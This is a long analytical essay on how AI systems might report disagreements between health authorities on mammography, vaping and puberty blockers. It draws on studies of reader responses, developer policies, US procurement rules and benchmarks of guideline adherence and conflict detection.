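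The system can avoid this by separating statements about advice from statements about evidence. "The US task force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40" is about advice, and "Starting at 40 prevents about 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 women, according to the models" is about evidence. Both are as true in Windsor as in Detroit. But if the system shortens the first statement to "women should start at 40", a reader will take it as a conclusion about mammograms.

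Some facts differ between countries, such as the risk of rheumatic fever after a sore throat. A vape sold in England, where the law limits nicotine, may also be less addictive than one from a country with no limit. In these cases the answer should depend on the local risk or product. An authority's location is only a rough guide to either, and often a poor one. If a 13-year-old moves from London to Melbourne, a puberty blocker will still affect her bones in the same way.

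Following the national authority is therefore a good rule for telling people what their doctor will advise, but a bad one for telling them whether a treatment works. People often ask both at once. A parent who types "Are puberty blockers safe?" may want to know what the studies found, what the local clinic thinks, or whether it is worth asking for a referral.

### Choosing the rule in advance

A defender of selection rules could accept all this and still argue that any rule fixed in advance is better than none. Without one, the system could quote the Cass Review to one user and the Endocrine Society to the next, or always quote whichever body its developers prefer. For much the same reason, systematic reviewers register their methods before they start.

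A fixed rule would prevent some abuses, but a developer choosing one today already knows the verdicts, whereas reviewers register their methods before they know what the studies will show. In the table, the most recent verdicts are ACP's, WHO's and Australia's. Choosing the verdict most cautious about treatment instead would lead to nearly the same advice on mammograms and the same answer on vaping, but the opposite answer on blockers. A developer who opposed blockers could therefore choose caution over recency and describe the choice as a neutral principle. The rule would be harder to rig for disagreements that haven't happened yet.

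Even with a fixed rule, someone also has to decide whether interim advice counts as a verdict, which American body represents the country, and what caution means. The people who used Jadad's procedure all had the same rule in advance, yet most of the replicators' choices differed from theirs. More precise instructions would reduce this discretion, but whoever writes them can usually see which verdict they will produce.

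Preventing favouritism is also not enough to justify a rule. A coin toss would prevent it better than any of these rules, because no developer could predict the result, but nobody would accept a coin toss as a reason to tell a smoker that vaping is harmful or a parent that blockers are safe. A fairly chosen rule can still pick the wrong verdict, and a user who hears only that verdict can't tell that another body read the same studies and disagreed.

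## Whether naming the split is enough

An AI system could avoid choosing a verdict by telling the user that the authorities disagree. This is better than presenting one body's advice as the only advice, but it can still mislead, and it leaves out most of what the user needs to decide.

### The case for a bare report

If an AI system reports that authorities disagree about when to start mammograms, the statement is true, and anyone can check it by opening two guidelines. The system doesn't have to grade studies or decide how many false alarms a prevented death is worth, so it stays within its role of deferring to authorities. A rule requiring the system to report the disagreement is also easy for developers to enforce, because a tester can quickly see whether an answer mentions both sides.

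Hearing about a disagreement early may also do less damage than finding out later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes an online randomised trial in the UK in November 2020, before the results of the COVID-19 vaccine trials were widely known. Participants read a made-up announcement that sounded either certain or uncertain about how well a vaccine worked, then read new information that conflicted with it. The conflict reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more when the announcement had sounded certain. A woman who hears only "start at 40" from an AI system and later reads that the American College of Physicians (ACP) advises differently is in a similar position.

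A patient may well hear about the disagreement. Roughly 50% to 75% of patients see conflicts in cancer screening guidelines, according to *Conflicting health information*, but awareness varies a lot. In the focus groups described in *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women*, only one woman had heard of any controversy over mammograms, and she remembered it only after prompting.

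### Where it misleads

The US task force and the ACP seem to accept roughly the same benefit from mammograms at 42, and both face the same uncertainty about how many deaths screening prevents. But someone who hears that doctors disagree about these mammograms will naturally suppose that nobody knows what they do, or that one group has misread the trials.

Reporting only the disagreement is worse for e-cigarettes, because the two headlines answer different questions. A smoker who hears that health authorities disagree about how harmful vaping is may conclude that it could be as bad as smoking, even though WHO itself has accepted that vapers take in fewer toxins than smokers.

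The most serious problem arises when one position has little support. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism at the behest of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The page now treats a link as possible, although a large body of research has disproved one, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The American Medical Association (AMA) replied that "decades of scientific studies" show no link, as quoted in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*. American authorities therefore do disagree about whether vaccines might cause autism, but an AI system that told a parent only this would create false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when they are not. *A dangerous balancing act* notes that this bias usually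 comes from trying to avoid bias.

Raising doubt without asserting anything false can change people's minds. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a study led by the psychologist Robert Böhm, tested the old and new CDC wording on 2,989 American adults. One group read the earlier statement that there is no link, another read the revision, and a third read neither. Those who read the revision saw vaccines as riskier, were less inclined to get the recommended ones, and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The revision also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, so a neutral sentence about disagreement would probably do less harm.

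The usual remedy is to give each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe two ways for journalists to do this in a public discussion: inviting more defenders of the consensus than deniers, or warning the audience about false balance beforehand. An AI system shouldn't rely on the first method by listing more supporters for one side, because the societies it lists may all have copied one guideline. It can achieve much the same as the second by telling the parent that one position has almost no research behind it. Checking the research behind each side also lets it distinguish the vaccine case from the mammogram case, where the American and Canadian panels both started from proper reviews of the trials.

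Telling users only that two bodies disagree gives them little help, even when it misleads nobody. Medical Economics (2025) reported a survey of 1,006 American adults about whose advice they would follow if the AMA and the CDC disagreed on vaccine safety. About 35% would follow the AMA, 16% would follow the CDC, and 21% would trust neither. People who know only that the two disagree have to go by reputation. That may work for vaccines, but it doesn't help a woman of 42 work out whether she would mind a false alarm. Others fall back on what they already believed. After hearing that experts disagreed about the age to start, many of the women in the focus groups still thought of it as 40.

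### A fuller answer

A more useful answer would have five parts:

1. the findings that the bodies share, in absolute numbers
2. each body's verdict, with its name and date
3. the step at which the bodies part, such as the question, the choice of studies or the weighing of benefits and harms
4. what the choice turns on for this user
5. what evidence would change the advice

The findings come first so that the reader doesn't assume that the disagreement is about them.

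Suppose an American woman writes that she is 42, that nobody in her family has had breast cancer, and that she wants to know whether to have a mammogram. A bare answer might be:

> Some medical authorities recommend that women at average risk start having mammograms at 40, and others recommend 50. It's best to talk to your doctor about what is right for you.

A fuller answer might be:

> If 1,000 women have mammograms every two years from 40 instead of from 50, computer models estimate that about one fewer dies of breast cancer (the models range from 0.9 to 3.2). Over their lifetimes, the women also have about 500 more false alarms and 65 more biopsies that find no cancer, and about two more are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trials point to a small benefit for women in their forties but can't rule out no benefit. The US Preventive Services Task Force (2024)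 recommends a mammogram every two years from 40. The American College of Physicians (2026) recommends talking to a doctor first, then having one every two years if you want it. The American College of Radiology (2026) recommends one every year. The task force and the physicians seem to accept similar numbers but disagree about whether the benefit is worth the harms. The radiologists also think needless diagnoses are rarer than the task force believes. Starting now makes sense if a false alarm would mean little more than a bad week for you, but waiting is also reasonable if it would be much worse. Having no affected relatives doesn't rule out a raised genetic risk. The benefit is probably larger if you are Black. Proof that screening in the forties prevents advanced cancers would strengthen the case for starting now, and a test that could tell aggressive cancers from slow-growing ones might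 change the advice for everyone.

The remark about relatives comes from the WISDOM trial. About 30% of the women whose genes indicated a higher risk had reported no relatives with breast cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the same article, the American Cancer Society's screening expert says the main thing missing is a way to tell aggressive cancers from slow ones.

The bare answer unintentionally takes a side if it includes "talk to your doctor" as a courtesy, because that is ACP's advice for women in their forties, while the task force recommends that they get a mammogram. It also suggests that some bodies would make these women wait until 50, although ACP would let them start now if they want to.

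After reading the fuller answer, she can decide for herself whether 500 false alarms are too many for one life. She also has three names and dates to look up, so if ACP changes its guidance next year, she can tell that the answer is out of date.

The longer answer has drawbacks. It is about seven times as long, and many people will skim it. Someone also had to choose which three bodies to name and which harms to count. "Starting now makes sense" comes close to advice, though it depends on how she feels about false alarms.

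Naming the split may also do little for people who have already made up their minds. *Preconceptions influence women's perceptions of information on breast cancer screening* reports interviews with women who had read a leaflet on the benefits and harms. Most could recall the benefits but only one harm, false alarms. They discounted facts that clashed with their views, and only one woman reconsidered her decision after hearing more. That is a reason to keep the answer short and put the important numbers near the top.

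For vaping, the fuller form adds what each body compares vaping with, so a smoker learns that switching cuts exposure to toxins, and a teenager who has never smoked learns that vaping only adds risk. For youth gender medicine, it adds that most of the bodies rate the evidence as weak but disagree about what to do until better evidence exists.

### Can findings be separated from values?

The five-part answer reports findings and values separately, but some philosophers of science think nobody can separate the two cleanly. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas revived and strengthened it in 2000.

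*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) reconstructs the argument before criticising it. Scientists who advise on policy have to accept or reject hypotheses while still uncertain. To do so, they must decide how large a chance of error to tolerate. Neither evidence nor logic determines how much is tolerable, so the decision involves a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be.

Rudner concludes that scientists can't avoid such value judgments. Betz thinks this conclusion is hasty, because a scientist could settle the matter by rolling a die, and it isn't clear which values that would express. Douglas's version of the argument avoids this problem. She argues that if a mistake could hurt people, a responsible scientist ought to consider the harm when deciding how much evidence to demand.

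Her example is dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. To judge whether low doses cause cancer, researchers have to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe threshold and one without. Regulators may shut down useful businesses if researchers wrongly find a danger, and the public goes on being exposed if researchers miss a real one.

The mammogram trials raise the same problem. For women in their forties, the 95% confidence interval for relative risk extends to 1.02, just above the value of 1 that means no effect, so a reviewer who requires 95% confidence can't conclude that screening prevents deaths at that age. On a rough calculation, an 80% interval would end at about 0.98, so a reviewer who accepts 80% confidence could draw that conclusion. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a needless mammogram has a reason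 to accept the lower standard.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Betz extends this to cases where nobody can give a probability. Scientists can then report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or make the finding conditional on an assumption. Both reviewers in the mammogram example could agree on the trials' best estimate, 8% fewer deaths, and on the interval around it.

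Douglas anticipated this move in 2009, writing that someone still has to judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, so "the need for values is not eliminable". The interval for the mammogram trials, for instance, depends on the assumption that the researchers ran them properly. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as facts everybody relies on, such as plutonium's toxicity. He also points out that Douglas herself recommends findings conditional on stated values.

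Betz's model is the author guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. When scientists barely understand a process, they should report only that. As understanding improves, they can give the direction of an effect, then its order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full distribution. An AI system could use a similar scale, giving a range for the deaths that mammograms prevent but only a direction for the effect of puberty blockers on bone density.

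The dispute continues. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel still has to "translate" claims and so doesn't escape the problem. On the other side, in *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) doubts that the argument works against an idealised scientist who reasons in probabilities, and in *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey.

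Betz seems right about individual statements. With enough hedging, people with very different values can accept the same sentence. But each hedge makes the sentence less useful. "It is possible that mammograms in the forties save lives" is beyond dispute, but it barely helps a woman of 42 decide whether to have one. Deciding where to stop hedging means judging what she needs to know and how bad it would be to mislead her.

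Hedging also can't settle which findings to include. The fuller answer above gives the number of false alarms but not the days of worry they cause, and deaths from breast cancer but not deaths from all causes. Each choice is defensible, but each slightly favours one side. The system can reduce this problem by including the harms and benefits each body emphasises, but it can't include everything.

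The findings in a fuller answer won't be completely free of values, but the distinction is still useful. A reader who sees "8% fewer deaths, possibly no reduction" can apply her own standard of proof, whereas one who sees only "recommended" or "not recommended" has to accept the panel's.

### Explaining a split can also take a side

When a system explains why two bodies disagree, either body could reject the explanation. If it attributes the mammogram dispute to values, the radiologists can object that ACP has the facts wrong about overdiagnosis. If it tells a parent that everyone agrees the evidence on puberty blockers is weak, the American Psychiatric Association can point to the Utah report it has recommended, which found that the evidence supports treatment.

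If an AI system calls a factual dispute a difference in values, it protects whichever side has misread the studies, because nobody can refute a preference. Mistaking a difference in values for a factual dispute makes a panel look incompetent when it only gave more weight to a harm. A confident wrong explanation may be worse than none, because it makes the user less likely to look further.

The bare report also depends on such judgments. To report that authorities disagree about vaping, a system has to decide that WHO and Public Health England were answering the same question, which they mostly weren't. It also has to decide who counts as an authority. These judgments are at least as contestable as the ones in a fuller answer, and the user can't see them.

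The best safeguard is to use the bodies' stated reasons where they exist. ACP, for example, cites the narrower balance of benefits and harms for people in their forties, and the American Cancer Society cites the higher cancer rate from 45. If a system attributes each reason to the body that gave it, readers can check the claim, and the system needn't endorse the reason.

A body's stated reason may not be its real one. A panel that expects trouble from its government or its members has a motive to give a more respectable reason. An AI system usually can't tell whether this has happened, so it should report the reason as the one the body gave. If two bodies explain their disagreement differently, as the radiologists and ACP do, the system should give the user both explanations. If the documents don't show where the bodies' reasoning diverges, the system can give the findings and verdicts and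 say that the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

### How readers respond to disagreement

Betz mentions a more practical worry that careful, qualified advice may be too nuanced for anyone to act on. He notes that the philosophers who raise this worry offer little detailed evidence for it. Experiments on readers now provide some, though most compare conflicting information with information that doesn't conflict, rather than a short answer with a longer one.

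In *Effects of Media Exposure to Conflicting Information About Mammography*, Nagler, Yzer and Rothman (2018) randomly assigned 1,474 American women aged 35 to 55 to see news stories about mammograms with no, low, medium or high conflict. More conflict led to more negative feelings about the story, more confusion and more backlash (resentment or rejection of health advice).

The effects can spread to other subjects. *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* (Nagler, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,716 American adults twice read news stories and social media posts on six health topics, including mammograms and carbohydrates. Half of the study's conditions featured conflict over the science or the advice. At least a week later, the participants rated advertisements for behaviours that experts agree on, such as eating fruit and vegetables, exercising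 and screening for colorectal cancer. Those who had read about conflict were more resistant to the advertisements and thought less of the behaviour they promoted. The University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people's receptivity to messages* (2021) attributes this mainly to backlash against health advice and research in general.

An AI system that often tells people that experts disagree could therefore weaken their trust in advice that isn't in dispute. This is a good reason to leave out trivial disagreements, but not to hide real ones, because the participants who saw no conflict read an account that made the science look more settled than it is. An experiment with 2,716 people can also detect effects too small to matter much to any individual.

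Other results are less consistent. Jesch (2023), in *Cascade of confusion*, ran several studies to find out why. In one, 200 adults read about the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both or neither. Unexpectedly, those who read only about the risks were less confused than the others. In a later experiment with 700 people, conflicting messages increased confusion and backlash compared with neutral ones, but only marginally reduced intentions to follow new health advice. In a survey of another 700, people who reported seeing more conflict were more inclined to follow health advice, once the analysis separated out the indirect effects of confusion and backlash. Conflict probably annoys and confuses people, but its effect on what they do is much less certain.

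Disagreement between sources also seems to do more damage than uncertainty that the sources share. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, asked people in the US and UK to imagine buying a new medicine. In one version, two sources both said it helps 30% to 70% of patients. In the other, one source said 30% and the other said 70%. Participants rated the sources' credibility from 0 to 100. They also chose between the medicine and alternatives with an exact chance of success, until the researchers found the exact chance participants considered equally good.

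The first experiment had 100 participants and described the sources as online bloggers. The second had 195 and varied the sources' occupation. In the table, d is the difference between the two versions, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Sources | Credibility: shared range | Credibility: conflict | d | Equally good exact chance: shared range | Equally good exact chance: conflict | d |
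|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers (first experiment) | 38.7 | 20.6 | 0.84 | 43.9% | 34.2% | 0.64 |
| Control group (second experiment) | 49.2 | 37.8 | 0.50 | 41.6% | 35.7% | 0.33 |
| Doctors | 62.2 | 51.2 | 0.48 | 45.7% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Politicians | 41.4 | 25.8 | 0.71 | 35.7% | 31.2% | 0.27 |

Doctors who disagreed were still about as credible as the control group's sources when those sources agreed. Conflict between doctors had a fairly small effect on choices, lowering the value of the medicine by about four percentage points. In the second experiment, the 36% of participants who didn't consider the conflicting sources any less credible tended to be more trusting in general. Participants made hypothetical choices about a drug they had never heard of, so the numbers may not apply to women who read about real review bodies.

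Even so, the results suggest that if two bodies accept the same range of estimates, the system should say so before it mentions that their advice differs. This is more accurate and probably reduces trust less. Doing the same with overdiagnosis would be dishonest, because merging the radiologists' figure and the task force's higher one into a single range would hide a real disagreement.

The results also suggest that reporting only that sources disagree may discourage people from acting. Participants found the medicine less attractive when the sources conflicted, although the range of possible success rates was the same. If people respond the same way to conflicting advice about mammograms, hearing that "authorities disagree" will lead some undecided women to delay screening. That may be the right choice for them, but the disagreement alone isn't a reason to make it.

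Giving a range seems to do little harm. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this on 10,519 people, using COVID-19 statistics. A range made the number seem at most slightly less trustworthy, and it didn't affect trust in the source. In an earlier experiment, 2,928 unvaccinated British adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced one that gave the side effects and uncertainties. The paper's title states its overall conclusion: *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

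There is also some evidence that explanations help. *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,604 American adults. Some read one of three short messages about how scientific discovery works before seeing conflicting health information, while a control group saw only the conflicting information. All three messages made people less inclined to argue against the science and improved their view of it. The messages were about science in general, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining a particular split would work as well. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by giving one group the bare mammogram answer and another the fuller one, then asking each group what the review bodies disagree about and what they themselves would do.

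## What AI developers require and what their systems do

An AI system is more likely to give a five-part answer like this if its developer asks for one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and the US government has requirements for the models it buys.

### The developers' own rules

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". The 27 October version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) says that on medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give people information, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. It should also add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. A good answer explains that the usual cause is a sudden drop in blood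 pressure, lists common reasons for it and describes when to see a doctor. Replying only "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule.

This works well for dizziness, but it doesn't settle whose information to give a woman of 42 who asks about mammograms. A model could follow the rule by reporting the advice of the US task force, the American College of Physicians (ACP), or both, with a disclaimer. OpenAI's investment example comes closer to handling a disagreement. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the model offers to look up analysts' reports and make a "bull and bear case", meaning the arguments for and against. A medical version would include the arguments for each body's advice, though it might not explain why the bodies differ.

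Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the medical rule. A hospital could tell its chatbot to follow only ACP's guideline. But if such an instruction materially changes an answer, OpenAI doesn't allow the model to apply it quietly in a way that misleads the user. For example, a model restricted to metric units should tell someone who asks for miles that it can't use them, then give the distance in kilometres. The hospital's chatbot should likewise tell a patient that it can't give other bodies' advice. This protection is weaker if the hospital marks its instruction as confidential, and the patient may then get only ACP's advice without learning that the hospital chose it.

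OpenAI also has broader rules about objectivity. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed objectivity and expressing uncertainty among the first version's defaults. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) included "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as part of seeking the truth with them. That would rule out choosing the Cass Review or the Endocrine Society for political reasons, but it might not rule out quoting whichever one the model found first.

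OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an 18 August update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summary doesn't mention authorities that disagree, but the clarification about premises could help when they do. If a parent asks why all doctors agree that puberty blockers are safe, a model can't correct the premise without bringing up the disagreement.

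Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it can affect answers on subjects that no specific rule covers. Judging how well that works for mammograms requires examining Claude's answers.

In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). A high score would be good evidence that a model behaves as OpenAI intends. But it wouldn't show that the model handles conflicting guidelines well, because it can satisfy the spec's medical rule by reporting just one of them.

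### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. On 11 December the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply them.

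The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement fits the problem better than OpenAI's medical rule does, because two careful guidelines that give different advice are a good example of contradictory information. A model would arguably break the requirement if it told a federal employee only what the task force recommends, but would probably meet it if it said only that authorities disagree.

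The second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

OMB doesn't define "reliable", and in youth gender medicine the definition affects what a model has to report. If an agency counts only the report from the US health department (HHS) as reliable, a model can repeat that report's verdict against treatment and have no contradiction to acknowledge. If the agency also counts the Endocrine Society's guideline, the model has to mention both. Either way, the government has taken a side in the dispute and is also judging whether answers about it are neutral.

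Agencies have to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the built-in instructions on how a model responds when reliable information conflicts. These instructions could be the most useful disclosure, because they would show whether a developer had told the model to prefer, say, the national authority. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

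The requirements don't apply to national security systems or to the chatbots that companies sell to the public, though they could still affect those chatbots because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Agencies have begun to implement them, and the Department of Energy (2026) covered them in an acquisition letter in May.

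The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, has proposed a standard clause as well. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, date the first draft to 6 March and the revision to 17 June. According to PubKGroup (2026), the revision keeps the two principles and would let the government evaluate models and require fixes. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model and so can't guarantee that it is neutral. The objection is fair as it applies to training, but a contractor may well control which documents its product gives the model to read, and those can change the answer a great deal.

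### Which country's guidance the models follow

Researchers could test this directly by asking models about mammograms at 42, vaping or puberty blockers and recording whether each answer followed one health body's position, blended several or reported the disagreement. None of the studies described here scored answers that way. In the closest recent one, Google researchers tested whether models give the right advice for a patient's region.

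In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that has a US edition and an international one. For 82 topics, they looked for differences between the editions, such as a diagnostic threshold or the first drug to try. They turned these into 731 pairs of patient cases, each with one answer key for the US and another for international practice. Seven of Google's Gemini models then wrote a plan for each patient, given the region. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded whether the plan followed the key for that region.

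| What the model had | US cases that followed the key | International cases that followed the key | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the region | 69% | 58% | 11 points |
| Web search as well | 69% | 62% | 6.5 points |
| The matching edition instead of web search | 82% | 77% | 5.4 points |

The percentages in the first two rows are approximate, because they come from working back from the average changes that the researchers report.

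Without any documents, all seven models did better on the US cases than on the international ones. About half of this gap remained when the models had the correct edition, which may be because the international cases are harder, or their guidance harder to apply, rather than because the models prefer American medicine. The other half disappeared when the models had the text, so it looks more like missing knowledge.

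Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models might mention NHS pathways, 999 calls or Hartmann's solution (a British name for a common intravenous fluid) while applying diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the US. A patient in the UK would have no reason to suspect that the advice was American, so an answer that openly cited an American guideline would be less misleading.

Doctors can pass these preferences on to patients. In a separate part of the study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases, then saw recommendations from a Gemini model and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed the reference guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. This is a benefit when the guidance is right for the patient. It also shows that doctors act on the model's suggestions, so a model that favoured one country's guidelines could lead doctors to favour them too.

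The main weakness is that Gemini models generated the cases, extracted the answer keys and graded the results. Physicians' ratings matched the automatic grades exactly in 89% of 200 sampled cases, but those cases came from the US guidance and didn't test the regional comparisons.

### How one verdict comes to dominate

A language model is trained to predict text, so advice that appears often in its training data becomes a more likely answer. If 80% of the passages about when to start mammograms follow one body's advice, a model that always gives the most likely answer will give that advice every time. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions in this way.

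Well-known research has a similar advantage. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from 8,533 Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 gave the expected answer to 59% of questions from the least-cited reviews and 79% of those from the most-cited ones. The reviews' age didn't seem to explain the difference. Both models are now old, but the cause probably isn't specific to them. A model may reproduce a famous American guideline much more accurately than an equally careful Canadian one.

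Training data also goes out of date. In another part of the Google study, models answered 630 cases based on recently revised American guidance. When given no documents, they followed the new version about 71% of the time and often fell back on the old advice. On mammograms, this could hide a disagreement. The US task force's 2016 advice was close to ACP's present advice, so a model that relied on the 2016 version might report that the two bodies agree.

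Web search can correct this, but it adds a selection step. The model turns the user's question into search queries, the search engine ranks the pages, and the model reads a few from the top. Suppose eight relevant pages follow the task force and two follow ACP. If the model reads one page, it will miss the disagreement unless that page mentions it. If it reads three at random, there is a 47% chance that all three follow the task force. The chance is higher if the search engine favours the task force because it is better known.

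The user's wording can affect which pages a search returns. A parent who types "puberty blocker risks" will probably get different pages from one who types "gender-affirming care for teenagers", even if both want to know the same thing. Location may help when the search engine uses it, but a single search can still return American or outdated pages. In the Google study, web search raised scores on the international cases by 4.2 points, while supplying the matching edition raised them by 18.9.

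The supplied text strongly affects the model's answer. When the researchers supplied the wrong regional edition, scores fell below those of models that had no documents at all. An outdated edition had the same effect on the revised cases. This reliance on the supplied text is useful if a hospital wants its chatbot to follow local practice, but a model given only one guideline will probably repeat it, even if its training included another.

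Giving the model every guideline is only a partial solution. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models did better with a short, relevant extract than with the full text, apparently because the full text contains distracting advice for other patients. Retrieving more than three documents brought little further improvement, for a similar reason. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to supply less text, which makes the model less likely to be given both sides of a disagreement. Extracting one short passage from each body's guideline might avoid this trade-off.

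### Noticing a disagreement and naming its source

A model that has seen both sides must still recognise that they conflict. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 whether each Cochrane review reported a discrepancy between randomised trials and observational studies. On cases that contained a discrepancy, GPT-5's F1 score was 0.13 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged discrepancies that were real with the share of real discrepancies that the model flagged.

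That result is less serious than it sounds because the model had to answer from memory. It also concerns conflicts between types of study, and a conflict between two named guidelines may be easier to spot. But when the correct answer was that there wasn't enough evidence, GPT-5 gave that answer only 37% of the time. A model with this tendency could easily report the University of York's "no conclusion" on puberty blockers as a yes or a no.

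Models have also been poor at naming their sources. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 on conversations, each generated around one of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The models had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. They identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but gave the right guideline title for only 4% to 30%, with GPT-5 doing best on titles.

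Naming the American College of Physicians is easier than recalling the exact title of its guideline, so these figures probably overstate the problem for users. Newer models may also do better. Still, attributing real advice to the wrong organization is a serious error when the user wants to know who disagrees with whom. Retrieval should help, because a retrieved guideline usually comes with its title and date.

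### Detecting conflicts with formal logic

A developer could also look for conflicts before a user asks a question. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) describes a system that finds conflicts by converting recommendations into pairs of conditions and actions. Xie and Du released it in April and tested it on 12 Chinese guidelines about SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease.

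The system works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts drug recommendations, and the system groups similar ones.
2. The model matches each disease, drug and test to a standard medical code.
3. It rewrites each recommendation as a rule, such as "if the patient has diabetes and moderate kidney disease, recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor".
4. A logic program called Z3 checks whether one patient could meet the conditions of two rules whose actions are incompatible.

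The last step separates three kinds of conflict. In an intrinsic conflict, the two rules have the same conditions. For example, patients on dialysis continue the drug under one rule and stop it under another. In an implication conflict, one rule covers a subset of the other's patients. In a local conflict, the two groups of patients partly overlap, as when one rule recommends the drug for kidney disease and another forbids it for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. A patient with both falls under both rules.

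The researchers found 37 intrinsic conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 2,442 local conflicts. Local conflicts make up 94% of these, although the paper's headline figure is 90.6%. Many local conflicts are not disagreements between experts. A kidney specialist who recommends the drug would usually accept that a patient with dangerously low blood pressure shouldn't take it, and may have seen no need to write that down. The intrinsic conflicts are closest to the splits over mammograms and puberty blockers.

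On a test set of 226 pairs of rules, the system found 90% of the conflicts, and 83% of the conflicts it flagged were real. GPT-5 found 19% when it read the rules without the logic program. The general models did worse when the researchers added as many as eight unrelated rules, as might happen when a search returns irrelevant pages.

The comparison favours the new system, because Xie and Du built the test set from its output and then had clinicians correct it. Any conflict that never appeared in that output is missing from the test, so the true detection rate is probably lower. The general models also date from 2025. In a separate check of 565 rules, the system converted 80% correctly. Its most common error was losing context, such as a section heading that limits the advice to people with diabetes. It also sometimes recorded "should be considered" as "recommend", which would make a conditional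 recommendation look strong.

The method could detect the disagreement over mammography, but the result would depend on how the model words one rule. The US task force's rule would be "if a woman is 40 to 74 and at average risk, recommend a mammogram every two years". The Canadian draft's would be "if she is 40 to 49 and at average risk, do not screen routinely". The women covered by the Canadian rule are a subset of those covered by the American one, so the program should report an implication conflict. But under the Canadian draft, an informed woman can still have a mammogram if she wants one. If the model records the action as "allow", the program will report at most a milder disagreement.

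The method would help less with vaping, because "harmful to health" is a finding with no action attached and a condition-action pair has no place for a comparator. The pair also leaves out the number of deaths prevented and the weight a panel gives to false alarms. The program could alert a developer that two bodies' guidelines conflict, but someone would still have to read both to find out why.

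### How tests penalise an answer that reports a split

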